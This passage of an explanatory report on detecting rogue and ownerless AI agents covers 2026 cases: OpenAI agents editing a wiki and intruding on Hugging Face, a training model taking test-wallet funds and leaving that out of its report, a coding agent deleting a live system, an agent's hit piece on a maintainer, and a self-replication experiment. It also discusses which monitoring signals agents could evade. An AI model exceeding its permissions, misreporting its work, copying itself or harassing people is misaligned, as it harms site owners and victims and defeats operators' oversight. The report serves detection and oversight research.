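On the first day, according to TechCrunch's *Another swarm of OpenAI agents reached the open internet* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson would not say whether the agents belonged to the company and complained that it had not had a chance to review the findings. The next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the "wiki incident" and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. The company called the incident a case of misalignment, meaning that an AI system had failed to follow human intentions, and argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such cases.

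This identified the operator, but not how many agents took part, which models they ran on or why they stopped. Nolan notes that OpenAI did not say what it had known or when. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but it would not give the date. Satter and Seetharaman, who broke the story for Reuters, report that Helmut Leitner, who hosts DSEwiki, received an unsigned email from OpenAI a few hours after Reuters presented its findings to the company.

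Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks before publication. The apparent staff visits date from 21 June, almost eleven weeks before publication. Both can be true if one team noticed in June and senior people heard much later, as happened with the message board in the Hugging Face case. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, notes in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that Reuters also reported resistance inside OpenAI to a wider investigation, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged one. Willison doubts that a cover-up would make sense when the evidence was on public websites.

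Other site owners have since made similar findings from their own logs. According to Watson's *KI-Agenten attackierten heimlich Wikipedia*, an investigation by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, attributed millions of automated requests and several unauthorised attempts to change pages to OpenAI's agents.

### The five questions for both cases

| Question | Hugging Face intrusion | DSEwiki |
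|---|---|---|
| Is software acting? | Yes, from the victim's log alone | Yes, from the pace of the edits |
| Does a language model choose the steps? | Yes; the log suggested it and transcripts confirmed it | Yes, judging by how the agents adapted |
| Does a person steer during the run? | No; agents gave one another orders | Almost certainly not, but the chains of thought are unpublished |
| Did the operator permit the action? | No; the test allowed attacks only on its own targets | No; OpenAI calls it misalignment |
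| Can an operator still stop it? | Yes; OpenAI began to stop the runs on 19 July | Yes, though OpenAI has not explained the halt on 22 June |

Both groups were therefore rogue agents with an operator. They directed themselves and acted without authorisation, but OpenAI controlled the machines, the models and the accounts. An outsider who concluded that nobody could stop them because nobody was steering them would have been seriously mistaken in both cases.

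OpenAI's ability to stop the agents was of little use until someone there decided to use it. Many of the runs behind the Hugging Face attack had already ended by the morning of 12 July, a week before the company began to shut the test down. On 19 July, the day OpenAI started stopping runs, agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. The answer to the fifth question was still yes, but an operator might soon lose the ability to stop agents that control its machines.

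### Which traces experts trust

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce published on 23 June, lists 12 traces that an AI system outside human control might leave and that outsiders could look for. It rates how feasible each trace is to collect and how useful it is for detection. The paper draws on a review of research and 14 interviews with specialists in fields such as AI security, cyber operations, human rights investigations and the tracking of weapons programmes. The interviews followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what a speaker says but not reveal who said it.

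| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Users' published transcripts of an AI system disobeying or manipulating | High | High |
| Doing far more than the task needs, or skill out of proportion to the goal | High | High |
| Traffic to the companies that run AI models | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that hide what a system is really doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copies spreading across servers | Low, or high with a regulator's access | High |
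| Typical habits of agents' servers, such as preferred domains | Medium | Medium |
| Continuous activity at a pace no person could keep | Medium | Low |

The paper gives timing a low rating because it is "easily mimicked". This matches the difficulties on Moltbook, where evenly spaced posts could come from a script as easily as from a self-directed agent.

The experts put more trust in outputs, meaning what a system produces and how that compares with what it was asked to do. The paper singles out over-thoroughness and a mismatch between ability and goal, such as the skills of a government hacking team applied to a trivial task. People with rare skills usually spend their time on more important work, and a script does only what its author planned. The ratings are judgements, and nobody has measured how often these signs appear in ordinary human or automated activity. According to the paper,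 the framework has not been validated on real incidents because none had been confirmed.

Within three months, the two OpenAI cases provided something close to a test. On the wiki, agents coordinated, backed up their pages against a moderator and probed network restrictions to look up things like smoking rates in 1990. Anyone who read the posts could have seen the mismatch between effort and goal. Hugging Face could see skilled intruders but not their goal, and without the goal, an attack on a major AI platform looks proportionate. Outputs are therefore a strong sign mainly when the task is visible, which it often isn't to a victim.

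Checking a system's account of its actions against what it did also requires two sets of records. The altered transcripts in the Hugging Face case were a small example, and only people with access to OpenAI's data could have found them.

### Watching traffic to model providers

According to the paper, the interviewees had most confidence in network traffic. The most capable models run on the servers of a few companies, and an agent that uses one must contact such a company every time it needs to reason. The paper argues that this dependence is growing because AI developers increasingly improve models by letting them reason for longer, not only by training them on more computers. It calls this bottleneck the most reliable place for detection at present. Someone pretending to be an agent may produce none of this traffic.

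Traffic to a model provider is a sign that a model is in use, not that it is running without human direction. An agent whose every step is approved by a person sends the same requests as an agent working alone, and so does an ordinary customer-service chatbot. Many legitimate programs contact model providers all day, so the base rate problem applies here too. The sign is most useful on a machine that has no reason to contact a model, such as a hospital's print server.

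The paper says that outsiders can monitor this bottleneck without privileged access, but it also says that the companies able to see it are cloud providers and sellers of model access, which are not the ones watching for loss of control. The second statement seems closer to the truth, because a network's owner can see its own machines contacting a provider, but an independent researcher cannot see that on anyone else's network. The paper recommends formal arrangements for sharing data between infrastructure companies and independent monitors, which would be unnecessary if the traffic were public.

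An agent running on a downloaded model on its owner's computer sends no such requests, and the paper acknowledges that outsiders can see less as agents move from the cloud to local machines. As the OpenAI cases show, when a developer runs its own agents on its own systems, much of the traffic between agent and model may never cross a network that anyone else can monitor. This method would have helped Hugging Face little in July, and OpenAI could see everything but was not monitoring it.

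Behaviour alone is a largely unreliable way to tell agents from people, because each can imitate the other. The evidence that identified OpenAI's agents on the wiki came instead from address registrations, requests from a tool that only OpenAI runs, and a halt that matched visits from OpenAI's offices. An impostor can copy a writing style in minutes but would need someone inside the company to copy the timing of that halt.

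The paper also warns about a loss of control in which the agent hides nothing. As agents prove useful, people check their work less carefully and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give away. In December 2025 a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was given a routine repair job, decided that the quickest solution was to delete and rebuild a live system, and caused a 13-hour outage. Software was plainly acting, and its operator was known throughout. To detect such cases, the paper recommends watching how the people around an agent respond to it. At OpenAI, that would have meant looking at what staff did with the alert on 27 June.

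## Persistence, spending and adaptation without an operator

Nobody was steering OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face or on the German wiki, but OpenAI could still switch them off. An ownerless agent has no operator who can do that. To show that an agent is ownerless, an investigator has to establish that nobody holds its passwords or keys or pays its bills, which is harder than finding someone who does. Monitors usually propose three signs, all of which have ordinary explanations: the agent keeps running after its operator has gone, it pays its own expenses, or it gets past obstacles that nobody prepared it for.

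| Sign | Claim | Ordinary explanations | Observation that would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | The agent runs without anyone behind it | Prepaid server, forgotten schedule, second person with access | Activity after all old payments have run out and investigators have ruled out everyone with access |
| Spending | The agent supports itself | A person's card, a person with a copy of the wallet's key, stolen services | Hosting paid for from a wallet whose key no person has ever held |
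| Adaptation | The agent decides for itself | An operator editing the script or prompt, alternatives written in advance | Quick responses to obstacles that nobody could have foreseen, under unchanged instructions |

### Activity after the operator has gone

An agent needs a machine to run on, access to a language model and accounts to act through. An operator can pay for all of these in advance, so an agent that is still active weeks after its operator is arrested or the operator's card is cancelled may be running on those earlier payments.

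ColonistOne is an agent that Jack Parnell, a developer in England, set to work in February 2026 promoting a social network for agents. According to Hindustan Times' *Strange new world*, it sent 2,150 emails to journalists and academics between June and September, asking whether its results were new. Parnell hadn't expected this. He pays $80 to $100 a month to run the agent, though some recipients may have thought it was running without anyone's control. He points out that Anthropic could withdraw the model, or a damaged disk could destroy the agent's memory files. If Parnell vanished, the emails could continue until his payments lapsed, and the recipients would notice no change.

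In an invented case, police arrest an operator on 1 March and seize his devices. He had paid for model access until 31 March and for a server until 30 April.

| Agent still active on | Old payments still in force | What the activity adds |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March | Model access and server | Nothing, since he had paid for everything |
| 15 April | Server | Someone or something has found another source of model access |
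| 15 May | None | Someone or something has also found another machine |

Even in May, a business partner who knows the password could have renewed both. If the program is only a script, it needs no model access, and a forgotten scheduled task on an office computer could keep it running until somebody unplugs the machine.

Persistence without an operator is stronger evidence of a self-supporting agent the longer it lasts. If 90% of self-supporting agents and 60% of ordinary automated programs are still active a week after losing their operators, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5. If the shares after a year are 50% and 1%, the ratio is 50. This assumes that ordinary programs stop when their bills go unpaid, but some have no bills to pay.

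Conficker is the best-known example. This worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft patched in 2008. Infected computers regularly contacted a command system for instructions. Researchers took over that system and replaced it with a sinkhole, a server that records the calls. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, analysed the sinkhole's data six years later and found nearly a million machines still infected, although the attackers had abandoned the worm. CIO's *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete* reports that the worm kept infecting computers even after the researchers had taken over.

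Conficker needed no money because its victims supplied the computers and the electricity. How long it lasted varied by country. Finland made a special effort to control it, while Norway and Sweden kept it under control without a programme of their own, according to CIO. The worm was the same everywhere and had no operator, so these differences probably reflect how well people looked after their computers.

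On the five questions, Conficker differs from an ownerless agent only in that no language model chose its steps. A monitor who saw only that something had kept running for six years without its operator could not tell which of the two it was. For malware that runs on other people's machines, the likelihood ratio of persistence is close to 1 however long the malware lasts.

### What a good natural experiment would need

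A natural experiment is an event outside researchers' control that separates cases as an experiment would. Arrests, bankruptcies and account suspensions could all serve. The event needs a known date and a cause unrelated to the agent's behavior. If operators tend to abandon agents that have become expensive, those agents will already differ from the others when the comparison begins.

Investigators would then need a full list of who had access, including partners, employees and anyone with a saved password. This is the hardest requirement to meet, because a person who has never used a password leaves no trace of knowing it. They would also need the end date of each prepaid service, which hosting companies and model providers can supply.

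The experiment also needs comparison groups, especially ordinary scripts that lost their operators in the same event. Suppose 20 agents and 20 scripts lose their operators on the same day. If 8 agents and 7 scripts are still active a month later, the result is almost no evidence that agents persist differently from scripts. If 3 agents and no scripts are still active after all the operators' payments have lapsed, those three are worth investigating to find out who or what is paying for them.

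Moltbook's reset met some of these conditions, but researchers didn't know who controlled which account, and the accounts that fell silent may have done so only because their owners didn't bother to reconnect them.

### Who holds the money

A payment on a person's card is evidence that an agent has an operator, although paying for something is sometimes treated as a step towards independence. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes an agent assigned to scan a network run by hobbyists. In May 2026 it rented five large servers from Amazon's cloud business for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. The bill reached $6,531.30 in 24 hours. Nobody had approved the spending, but the bill went to the operator, who asked the community for donations. Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894.

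A cryptocurrency wallet makes the operator harder to identify. Anyone who knows its private key, a secret number that authorises payments, can spend the money, and the public record of transactions shows the wallet but not who used the key. Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on X, became famous in 2024 as an AI with a fortune. IQ.wiki, a cryptocurrency encyclopedia, reports that the chatbot received a $50,000 donation from a venture capitalist and that its holdings later passed $832,000 after a token it promoted surged in value. But the site also quotes a post by the chatbot's creator, Andy Ayrey, saying that he managed the wallet and would transfer it to a legal entity. Jakobson reports in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* that Ayrey later sold some of the tokens privately, on condition that the buyer hold them responsibly. A person therefore made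 the financial decisions, though the chatbot may have inspired the donations.

An agent can also spend from a wallet that neither it nor its operator owns. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes an OpenAI model in training that was updating a cryptocurrency trading app on 26 June 2026. The model needed tokens to pay a fee on a test network and took them from a wallet without permission. The tokens had little real value. According to Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*, the wallet's recovery phrase (a list of words from which anyone can recreate the key) was already public, so the public record would not have shown whether the model, the wallet's owner or a stranger had paid. The agent was rogue by the definition used here, but OpenAI was running it.

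### An agent that held its own password

In October 2024, a group from Nous Research, an AI company, and Teleport, a project linked to the cryptocurrency research group Flashbots, tried to create an AI agent whose credentials no person held. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes the result, an agent called TEE_HEE with an X account and a cryptocurrency wallet. The group criticized Truth Terminal because a person pasted in its posts and held its passwords, so outsiders could not check who was making the decisions.

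TEE_HEE ran in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or alter while the program runs. The program created the wallet's key and new account passwords there, so its builders never saw them. The hardware also issued a signed certificate identifying the exact program, which outsiders could compare with the published code.

This is much better evidence than an operator's promise, because nobody can prove that they have forgotten a password. But TEE_HEE was never ownerless, even in its first week, because several parties could still intervene. The builders could switch off the machine, and after seven days the program would release the account's credentials to them. TEE_HEE got its text from a model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to AI models, and the builders acknowledged that they had to trust it. X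 could presumably have suspended the account at any time. The builders also supplied the machine, so the agent didn't need its wallet to stay online.

The certificate also doesn't show that a language model was making the choices. A script that posted a stored joke every half hour could get the same kind of certificate. OpenAI's agents on the wiki had no certificate, and almost certainly nobody was steering them, so Nous Research goes too far when it argues that an agent without one is only a sophisticated puppet.

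### Paying for its own hosting

An agent would be financially independent if it earned money, spent it on hosting and used a wallet whose key no person had held. It would not need much money. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, put the cost of renting hardware for a small but capable model at $1 to $2 an hour, which comes to about $720 to $1,440 a month if it runs continuously. ColonistOne costs far less because Anthropic runs its model and spreads the cost over many customers.

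An agent might not need an income either. A single gift the size of Truth Terminal's $50,000 would pay for the smaller model for roughly three to six years, which makes it another form of prepayment. Investigators should therefore check where the money came from as well as whether the bills are paid.

The 2025 and 2026 cases come closer to self-support, but the money or equipment still belonged to someone else. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mentions a December 2025 study by scientists linked to Alibaba, who operated an experimental agent that escaped its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission.

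A more worrying case is an agent that the security company Symantec discovered in the summer of 2026, when the agent contacted one of Symantec's decoy AI services. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) explains that the agent uses the computing power of AI services that their owners have left exposed, so the victims pay for its reasoning. It also carried software for mining cryptocurrency. According to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, Symantec thought the agent was designed to sustain itself, with each break-in able to fund the next. Tracing the bills would lead to the victims, but somebody wrote the agent's instructions, and the operators presumably expected to collect the proceeds.

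| Case | Who or what paid | Who controlled the money | Who could intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with the $6,531 bill, 2026 | Its operator | Its operator | Operator, Amazon |
| Truth Terminal, from 2024 | Donors and token holdings | Andy Ayrey | Ayrey |
| TEE_HEE, 2024 | Its builders supplied the machine | The sealed program | Builders, X, the model service |
| ColonistOne, 2026 | Jack Parnell | Parnell | Parnell, Anthropic |
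| OpenAI's model in training, 2026 | A stranger's test wallet | Anyone with the public phrase | OpenAI |
| Symantec's agent, 2026 | Its victims | Unknown, presumably its operators | Its operators; victims can close their own servers |

In none of these cases did an agent pay for its own hosting with money that no person could access. Bollinger and colleagues suggest using billing anomalies and purchases of computing power as evidence alongside network traffic. Such records could show that a wallet was paying for a server, but they can't rule out a person with a copy of the key, because a payment made with a copied key looks identical. Only evidence about how the key was created can rule that out, and TEE_HEE's certificate comes closest so far to providing it.

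### Solving a new obstacle

A program may get past an obstacle because a model found a way around it, an operator changed the instructions, or the script already contained alternatives. The first two can look alike from outside, especially if hours pass between the failure and the solution.

The pattern of failures helps to distinguish autonomous agents from human-operated bots. A script that meets an obstacle usually fails the same way until its operator notices, and then every copy changes at once. A model tends to try several approaches in quick succession, and separate copies may settle on different ones. In Air and colleagues' experiment, for example, agents with similar instructions set up each new machine differently. The pattern isn't conclusive, since agents that exchange notes can also change together.

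A monitor who controls a decoy can run a better test by changing it at random times. Suppose a visitor gets past each of ten such changes within a minute, and a person could watch the decoy for at most 12 hours a day. The chance that all ten changes fall within those hours is (1/2)^10, or about 1 in 1,000. If the changes are also unlike anything a script's author would have prepared for, a model is probably responding without human help.

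Persistence and adaptation don't show that an agent is ownerless. One of OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki made a backup page to outlast a moderator's deletions, though OpenAI could have stopped it at any time. The operators of Symantec's agent let it take up to 100,000 actions without approval. At ten seconds per action, it could work for more than 11 days while they did something else, and all its adaptations in that time would be part of their plan.

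The operator's records can show whether a person or the model found the solution. OpenAI's records include the reasoning of the model that used the test wallet. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* describes how the model first failed to get free tokens, then found 362 wallet addresses and one with enough money. It briefly considered whether using the money was ethical, and decided that the funds were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI had not supplied a funded wallet or permitted the model to use one it found. Together, these facts are good evidence that the model chose the workaround. But the model left the source of the money out of its final report, so someone who relied on that report would have had no reason to investigate. OpenAI discovered the incident only on 25 September, 91 days later.

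### Experiments on self-replication

An agent that could copy itself to new machines would be the hardest kind to switch off. METR analysed this threat in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published in November 2024. According to Air and colleagues, METR defined agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat.

AI companies had already included the ability to self-replicate in their safety rules, but they gave it less weight over time. Anthropic at first treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, then downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a category that does not hold up releases.

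Air and colleagues distinguish a model's ability to replicate from its tendency to do so. Earlier experiments had tested parts of that ability. In a 2025 experiment, an open-weight model succeeded in 70% of attempts when researchers gave it direct access to the target machine. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well on 15 of 20 groups of tasks related to replication, but the tests scored each skill separately.

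In May 2026 Air and colleagues at Palisade Research reported the first experiment they knew of that combined all the steps. They gave an agent on one machine a single instruction to break into another machine and set up a copy of an AI model there, along with the software that lets the model act. The target was a website they had built to be vulnerable. An attempt counted as a success if the copy answered requests. The paper's success rates exclude attempts in which the model refused, so the table gives rates with and without those attempts.

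| Model | Attempts | Refusals | Working copies | Success without refusals | Success in all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
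| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

Leaving out refusals makes sense for measuring ability, because a refusal doesn't show how capable the model is. But the rates from all attempts, including refusals, are a better guide to how often a model does this when told to.

The highest figure, 81%, measures Claude Opus 4.6's skill at setting up a different AI system, because the model was installing a copy of a Qwen model. Only the Qwen models copied themselves. Claude and GPT models run on their companies' servers, and in the experiment they had no access to their own weights, the numbers that make up a model.

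The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. After one instruction, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help. The researchers then ended the experiment. In separate trials with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell from 19% for the first copy to 9% for the second and 6% for the third.

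These rates are too low for a chain to last if each copy makes only one attempt. At 33%, each copy would produce a third of a successor on average. For the chain to grow, each copy would need to make more than three attempts on targets as weak as those in the experiment. Air and colleagues think the main difficulty outside a laboratory would be finding machines that have the right hardware and are also easy to break into. Their targets had no defences and contained login details that real websites rarely expose, and the agents already knew where the targets were.

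### What a laboratory result does to the odds

Two outside specialists told Live Science that the result was less dramatic than it sounded. Jeff Watkins, of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, described it as a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, of HIM Business School, called it a worm with a planner attached, but said the rapid improvement in success rates was new. Watkins thinks the more urgent worry is criminals who use such agents to speed up familiar attacks.

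Specialists quoted in the same article say that copying a large model would generate a lot of suspicious traffic. Air and colleagues agree that detection is possible in principle, but note that making a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. They also point out that large transfers are routine at organisations that work with AI. This weakens the traffic argument, because those organisations own most of the machines that could host a copy.

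The experiment should make a monitor take reports of self-copying agents more seriously, because it removes one reason for dismissing them. Suppose that before May 2026 a monitor estimated that 1 in 100,000 strange sightings was an ownerless agent, and afterwards raised the estimate to 1 in 10,000. If a sighting also has a sign that is 20 times as likely with an ownerless agent as without one, the probability that it is such an agent is about 0.2% under the new estimate, compared with about 0.02% under the old one, so it is still almost certainly something else.

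The result also makes the main rival explanation, that a person told the agent to copy itself, more likely, because a criminal could give a model the same instruction. Suppose an analyst thinks a self-copying agent is 50 times more likely to have been launched by a person than to have started copying itself unprompted. If the experiment makes both ten times more likely, the ratio is still 50 to 1. The models in the experiment were all following an instruction, so the result is, if anything, more relevant to the criminal explanation.

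Whether models would replicate without an instruction is a separate question. Air and colleagues cite a study in which more than half of the tested models tried to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a suitable system. The researchers set up those pressures, so the result doesn't show how often models would try this in ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, although its measure of the ability to replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

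A person could also create an ownerless agent on purpose. Someone who launches a self-copying agent and then loses track of the copies is responsible for them but can't stop them. So evidence that a person started an agent doesn't rule out that it is ownerless now.

### The search for a confirmed case

No confirmed case of an ownerless agent appears to have been published by late October 2026. The agents on DSEwiki, in Hugging Face's systems and on Tencent's cloud all turned out to have operators. They had looked mysterious mainly because those operators had not yet spoken publicly.

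Large counts of AI misbehavior don't fill the gap. According to Bollinger and colleagues, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found 698 credible incidents related to scheming in more than 183,000 published conversations between October 2025 and March 2026. But users had shared these conversations, so each involved a person who could presumably have closed the program.

The agent Symantec described comes closest to being a candidate, because its operators are unknown and it draws its resources from victims. The evidence is thin, though. The decoy recorded the agent's instructions but did not run its tools, and TechRadar notes that Symantec did not report how many systems the agent compromised. Nothing suggests that its operators have lost control of it. If police arrested them and seized their keys, and the agent went on choosing new targets for months, it would meet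 the definition. Like Conficker, it would then have survived largely because people had left their machines exposed.

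## People posing as agents, and planted evidence

Most of the misleading signs so far arose by accident. Tencent's agents probably called themselves Claude because of copied instructions or habits from training, and nobody designed Conficker to look like an ownerless agent. A person can also mislead on purpose, by writing in an agent's name or by planting evidence that points to someone else (a false flag). How much effort an impostor makes depends largely on what they hope to gain.

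### Writing as an agent for attention

One of Moltbook's most viral posts was a manifesto promising the end of the "age of humans". Peter Girnus, an American product manager, later said on X that he had posted it while posing as Agent #847,291. Desmarais, in *AI or human?*, quotes him joking that the year's best evidence for artificial general intelligence came from a human.

Girnus's confession is also only self-reported, and a false one would have brought him attention too. To test it, someone else could choose a phrase for him to post from the account. That would prove that he controlled the account, but not that he wrote the manifesto without a chatbot's help.

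The hoax needed no special access, because Moltbook accepted posts from any program that supplied an account's key. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, showed that a person could publish an "agent" post with a single web request. Wiz also found a key in the site's public code that, for a time, opened the whole database, including 1.5 million login tokens. According to iAfrica, Ian Ahl of Permiso Security told TechCrunch that anyone could take a token and pretend to be another agent.

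Wiz contacted Moltbook's developer at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and the last repair was finished at 01:00 the next morning. The first repair stopped strangers from reading the most sensitive tables but not from changing posts, which Wiz demonstrated by rewriting a live one. Analysts of the site's first days therefore can't be sure that a post was written by the named account or that its text is unchanged. Votes and reputation scores from that period are also doubtful, which matters for studies like that of Zerhoudi and colleagues, who used the reputation score to sort agents.

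The database also contained private messages in which users had shared working OpenAI keys. Someone who copied a key could run a language model with it, and the use would appear under the key owner's account in OpenAI's billing records.

Wiz found only 17,000 human owners behind the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each, and concluded that the network was largely people operating fleets of bots. The average is weak support for that conclusion because it counts registrations. NDTV's *Are Moltbook's AI Agents Truly Autonomous?* reports that Gal Nagli of Wiz said his own agent had registered hundreds of thousands of accounts. If he registered 500,000 of the 1.5 million, the average for everyone else would be about 59. Li counted only 55,932 accounts that had posted by 10 February, or about three for each of the 17,000 owners. None of these averages shows whether the owners direct their agents.

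Closing the database made it harder to hijack an agent, but an owner could still type a post and send it with the agent's token. Ami Luttwak, Wiz's chief technology officer, told Fortune that there is no definition of "an authentic AI". Matt Schlicht, who created Moltbook, maintained that the agents make their own decisions but said that people can influence them. The same account can act on its own and under human influence on the same day.

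### Selling human work as AI

Some businesses have a financial reason to pass people off as software. In April 2025, US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud. According to *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, he told investors that Nate's AI could buy goods on any shopping site without human help, except in occasional difficult cases. He raised more than $40 million partly through such claims.

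Prosecutors allege that the true automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed the purchases by hand. In autumn 2021, as the holiday season approached, Saniger allegedly had engineers build bots to handle some of the orders as well. He is presumed innocent unless convicted.

If the allegations are right, a customer who tapped "buy" could receive the same shoes whether an AI, a bot or a contractor completed the checkout. A retailer might have noticed that a person was filling in the form, but would have had no reason to connect this with Nate's claims to investors. The decisive evidence was an internal dashboard that tracked the automation rate. Prosecutors say Saniger restricted access to it and told employees the figures were a trade secret.

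Cryptocurrency offers a quicker way to profit, because a story about an AI can raise a token's price whether or not the AI controls anything. Buyers pushed up the price of a token that the chatbot Truth Terminal promoted, although a person managed the chatbot's wallet. In February 2026, someone created a coin called RATHBUN one to two hours after a story about an agent called MJ Rathbun began going viral on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers.

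The coin gave somebody a motive to stage the story, but it is weak evidence that anyone did. Opportunists can launch a coin about any popular story within minutes, so one would probably have appeared whether the story was genuine or staged. The agent's target, Scott Shambaugh, also thinks outsiders are more likely to have created the coin.

### Blaming the agent

Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. In February 2026 he closed a proposed code change from a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun. Willison thought the code was clearly AI-generated and noted that the account seemed to be running on OpenClaw, the program behind most Moltbook agents. The account replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh. 404 Media quotes the post's complaint that he had decided AI agents "aren't welcome contributors".

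A person who publishes such an attack under their own name risks their reputation and perhaps a lawsuit. If they can say that an agent wrote it and they didn't read it first, they face a charge of carelessness instead of malice. That excuse is hard to disprove because the operator usually has the only record of what the agent was told.

About a week later, MJ Rathbun's operator came forward anonymously. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (AI Incident Database, 2026) reproduces Shambaugh's analysis of the statement. The operator described a social experiment to test whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine, found projects by itself and kept a public blog. Most of the operator's messages to it were short, such as "respond how you want". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication.

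In Shambaugh's copy of the denial, the operator writes "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The word "not" is presumably missing, because the sentences before and after this one deny involvement.

The operator's account also differs slightly from the agent's. The operator claimed to have said only "you should act more professional" when the agent reported the criticism. In a later comment, which the AI Incident Database also reproduces, the agent wrote that it had been told to work things out with maintainers and not to "waste tokens arguing". Those could be separate messages, or the agent could have made up the wording. The agent had also claimed to have deployed itself, so Shambaugh reasonably gave the comment little weight.

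Shambaugh gave a 75% probability that the agent wrote and published the post without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a person was only pretending to be an AI. Several of his observations distinguish a person posing as an AI from the other two explanations much better than they distinguish those two from each other.

| Observation | If the agent acted alone | If the operator ordered the post | If there was no agent |
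|---|---|---|---|
| 59 hours of activity, day and night | Expected | Expected | Very unlikely |
| Long posts in quick succession, with invented facts | Expected | Expected | Possible with a chatbot |
| The operator denies giving the order | Expected | Expected | Expected, if the hoax continues |
| The agent apologises and attacks nobody else | Fairly likely | Less likely if the motive was trolling | Less likely if the motive was trolling |
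| The agent keeps running for six more days | Possible through neglect or curiosity | Possible | Possible |

The agent published the post 8 hours into the 59-hour stretch. Shambaugh called the stretch good evidence of autonomous operation, and it does show that the agent did the typing, since one person could not have kept that up. But an operator could have sent an order in a few seconds at any point in those eight hours. When Shambaugh published the activity data, he considered it unclear whether the operator had directed the attack.

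He also compared punctuation. The operator's statement has curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts have straight ones, so the operator probably wrote the statement in a word processor. This supports the view that there were two writers, but apostrophes are easy to change. For the third explanation, he mentions Li's estimate that about 54% of activity on Moltbook came from people. That figure is the share of accounts with irregular timing, so it doesn't measure how often people pretend to be agents.

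Shambaugh's strongest argument for the first explanation is that, when the post appeared, there was little reason to expect an attack on a software volunteer to go viral, so a publicity seeker would probably have chosen something else. But OpenClaw was already attracting enormous interest, and the operator needed something to happen in the "experiment" they had been running. Shambaugh's 75% estimate seems reasonable, but it is a judgement that isn't based on measured error rates.

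Both the agent and the operator published the file that defined the agent's personality. It calls the agent a "scientific programming God" and tells it to have strong opinions, champion free speech and not back down. The copies match except that the agent's lacks the last few lines. The match is weak evidence that the file is genuine, because the operator controlled the agent's blog and could have supplied both copies. Even if the file is genuine, it is unclear who wrote it. OpenClaw's standard file invites the agent to edit its own personality, and the operator didn't know when the line about not backing down had appeared.

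The file's one firm rule, which it worded more crudely, was not to be obnoxious or leak private information. The attack arguably broke the operator's instructions, which would make MJ Rathbun a rogue agent. But the operator also gave the broad instruction to "respond how you want."

The operator had switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did. The chat messages, the file's editing history and the logs of every provider involved might settle the matter, but none of them is public. Shambaugh had asked anyone claiming the agent to send him a unique key and post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. That test would show that the person controlled the account, but not whether the operator gave the order. The operator did show that they could upload to the agent's blog, and the GitHub account went quiet after Shambaugh asked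 for a shutdown. Both facts suggest that the agent always had an owner. The AI Incident Database lists the agent's deployer as unknown.

### GTG-1002 and the disputed 90%

The Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic stopped in September 2025 led to a dispute about how much of the work an AI had done. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the "tactical work" and that humans contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort.

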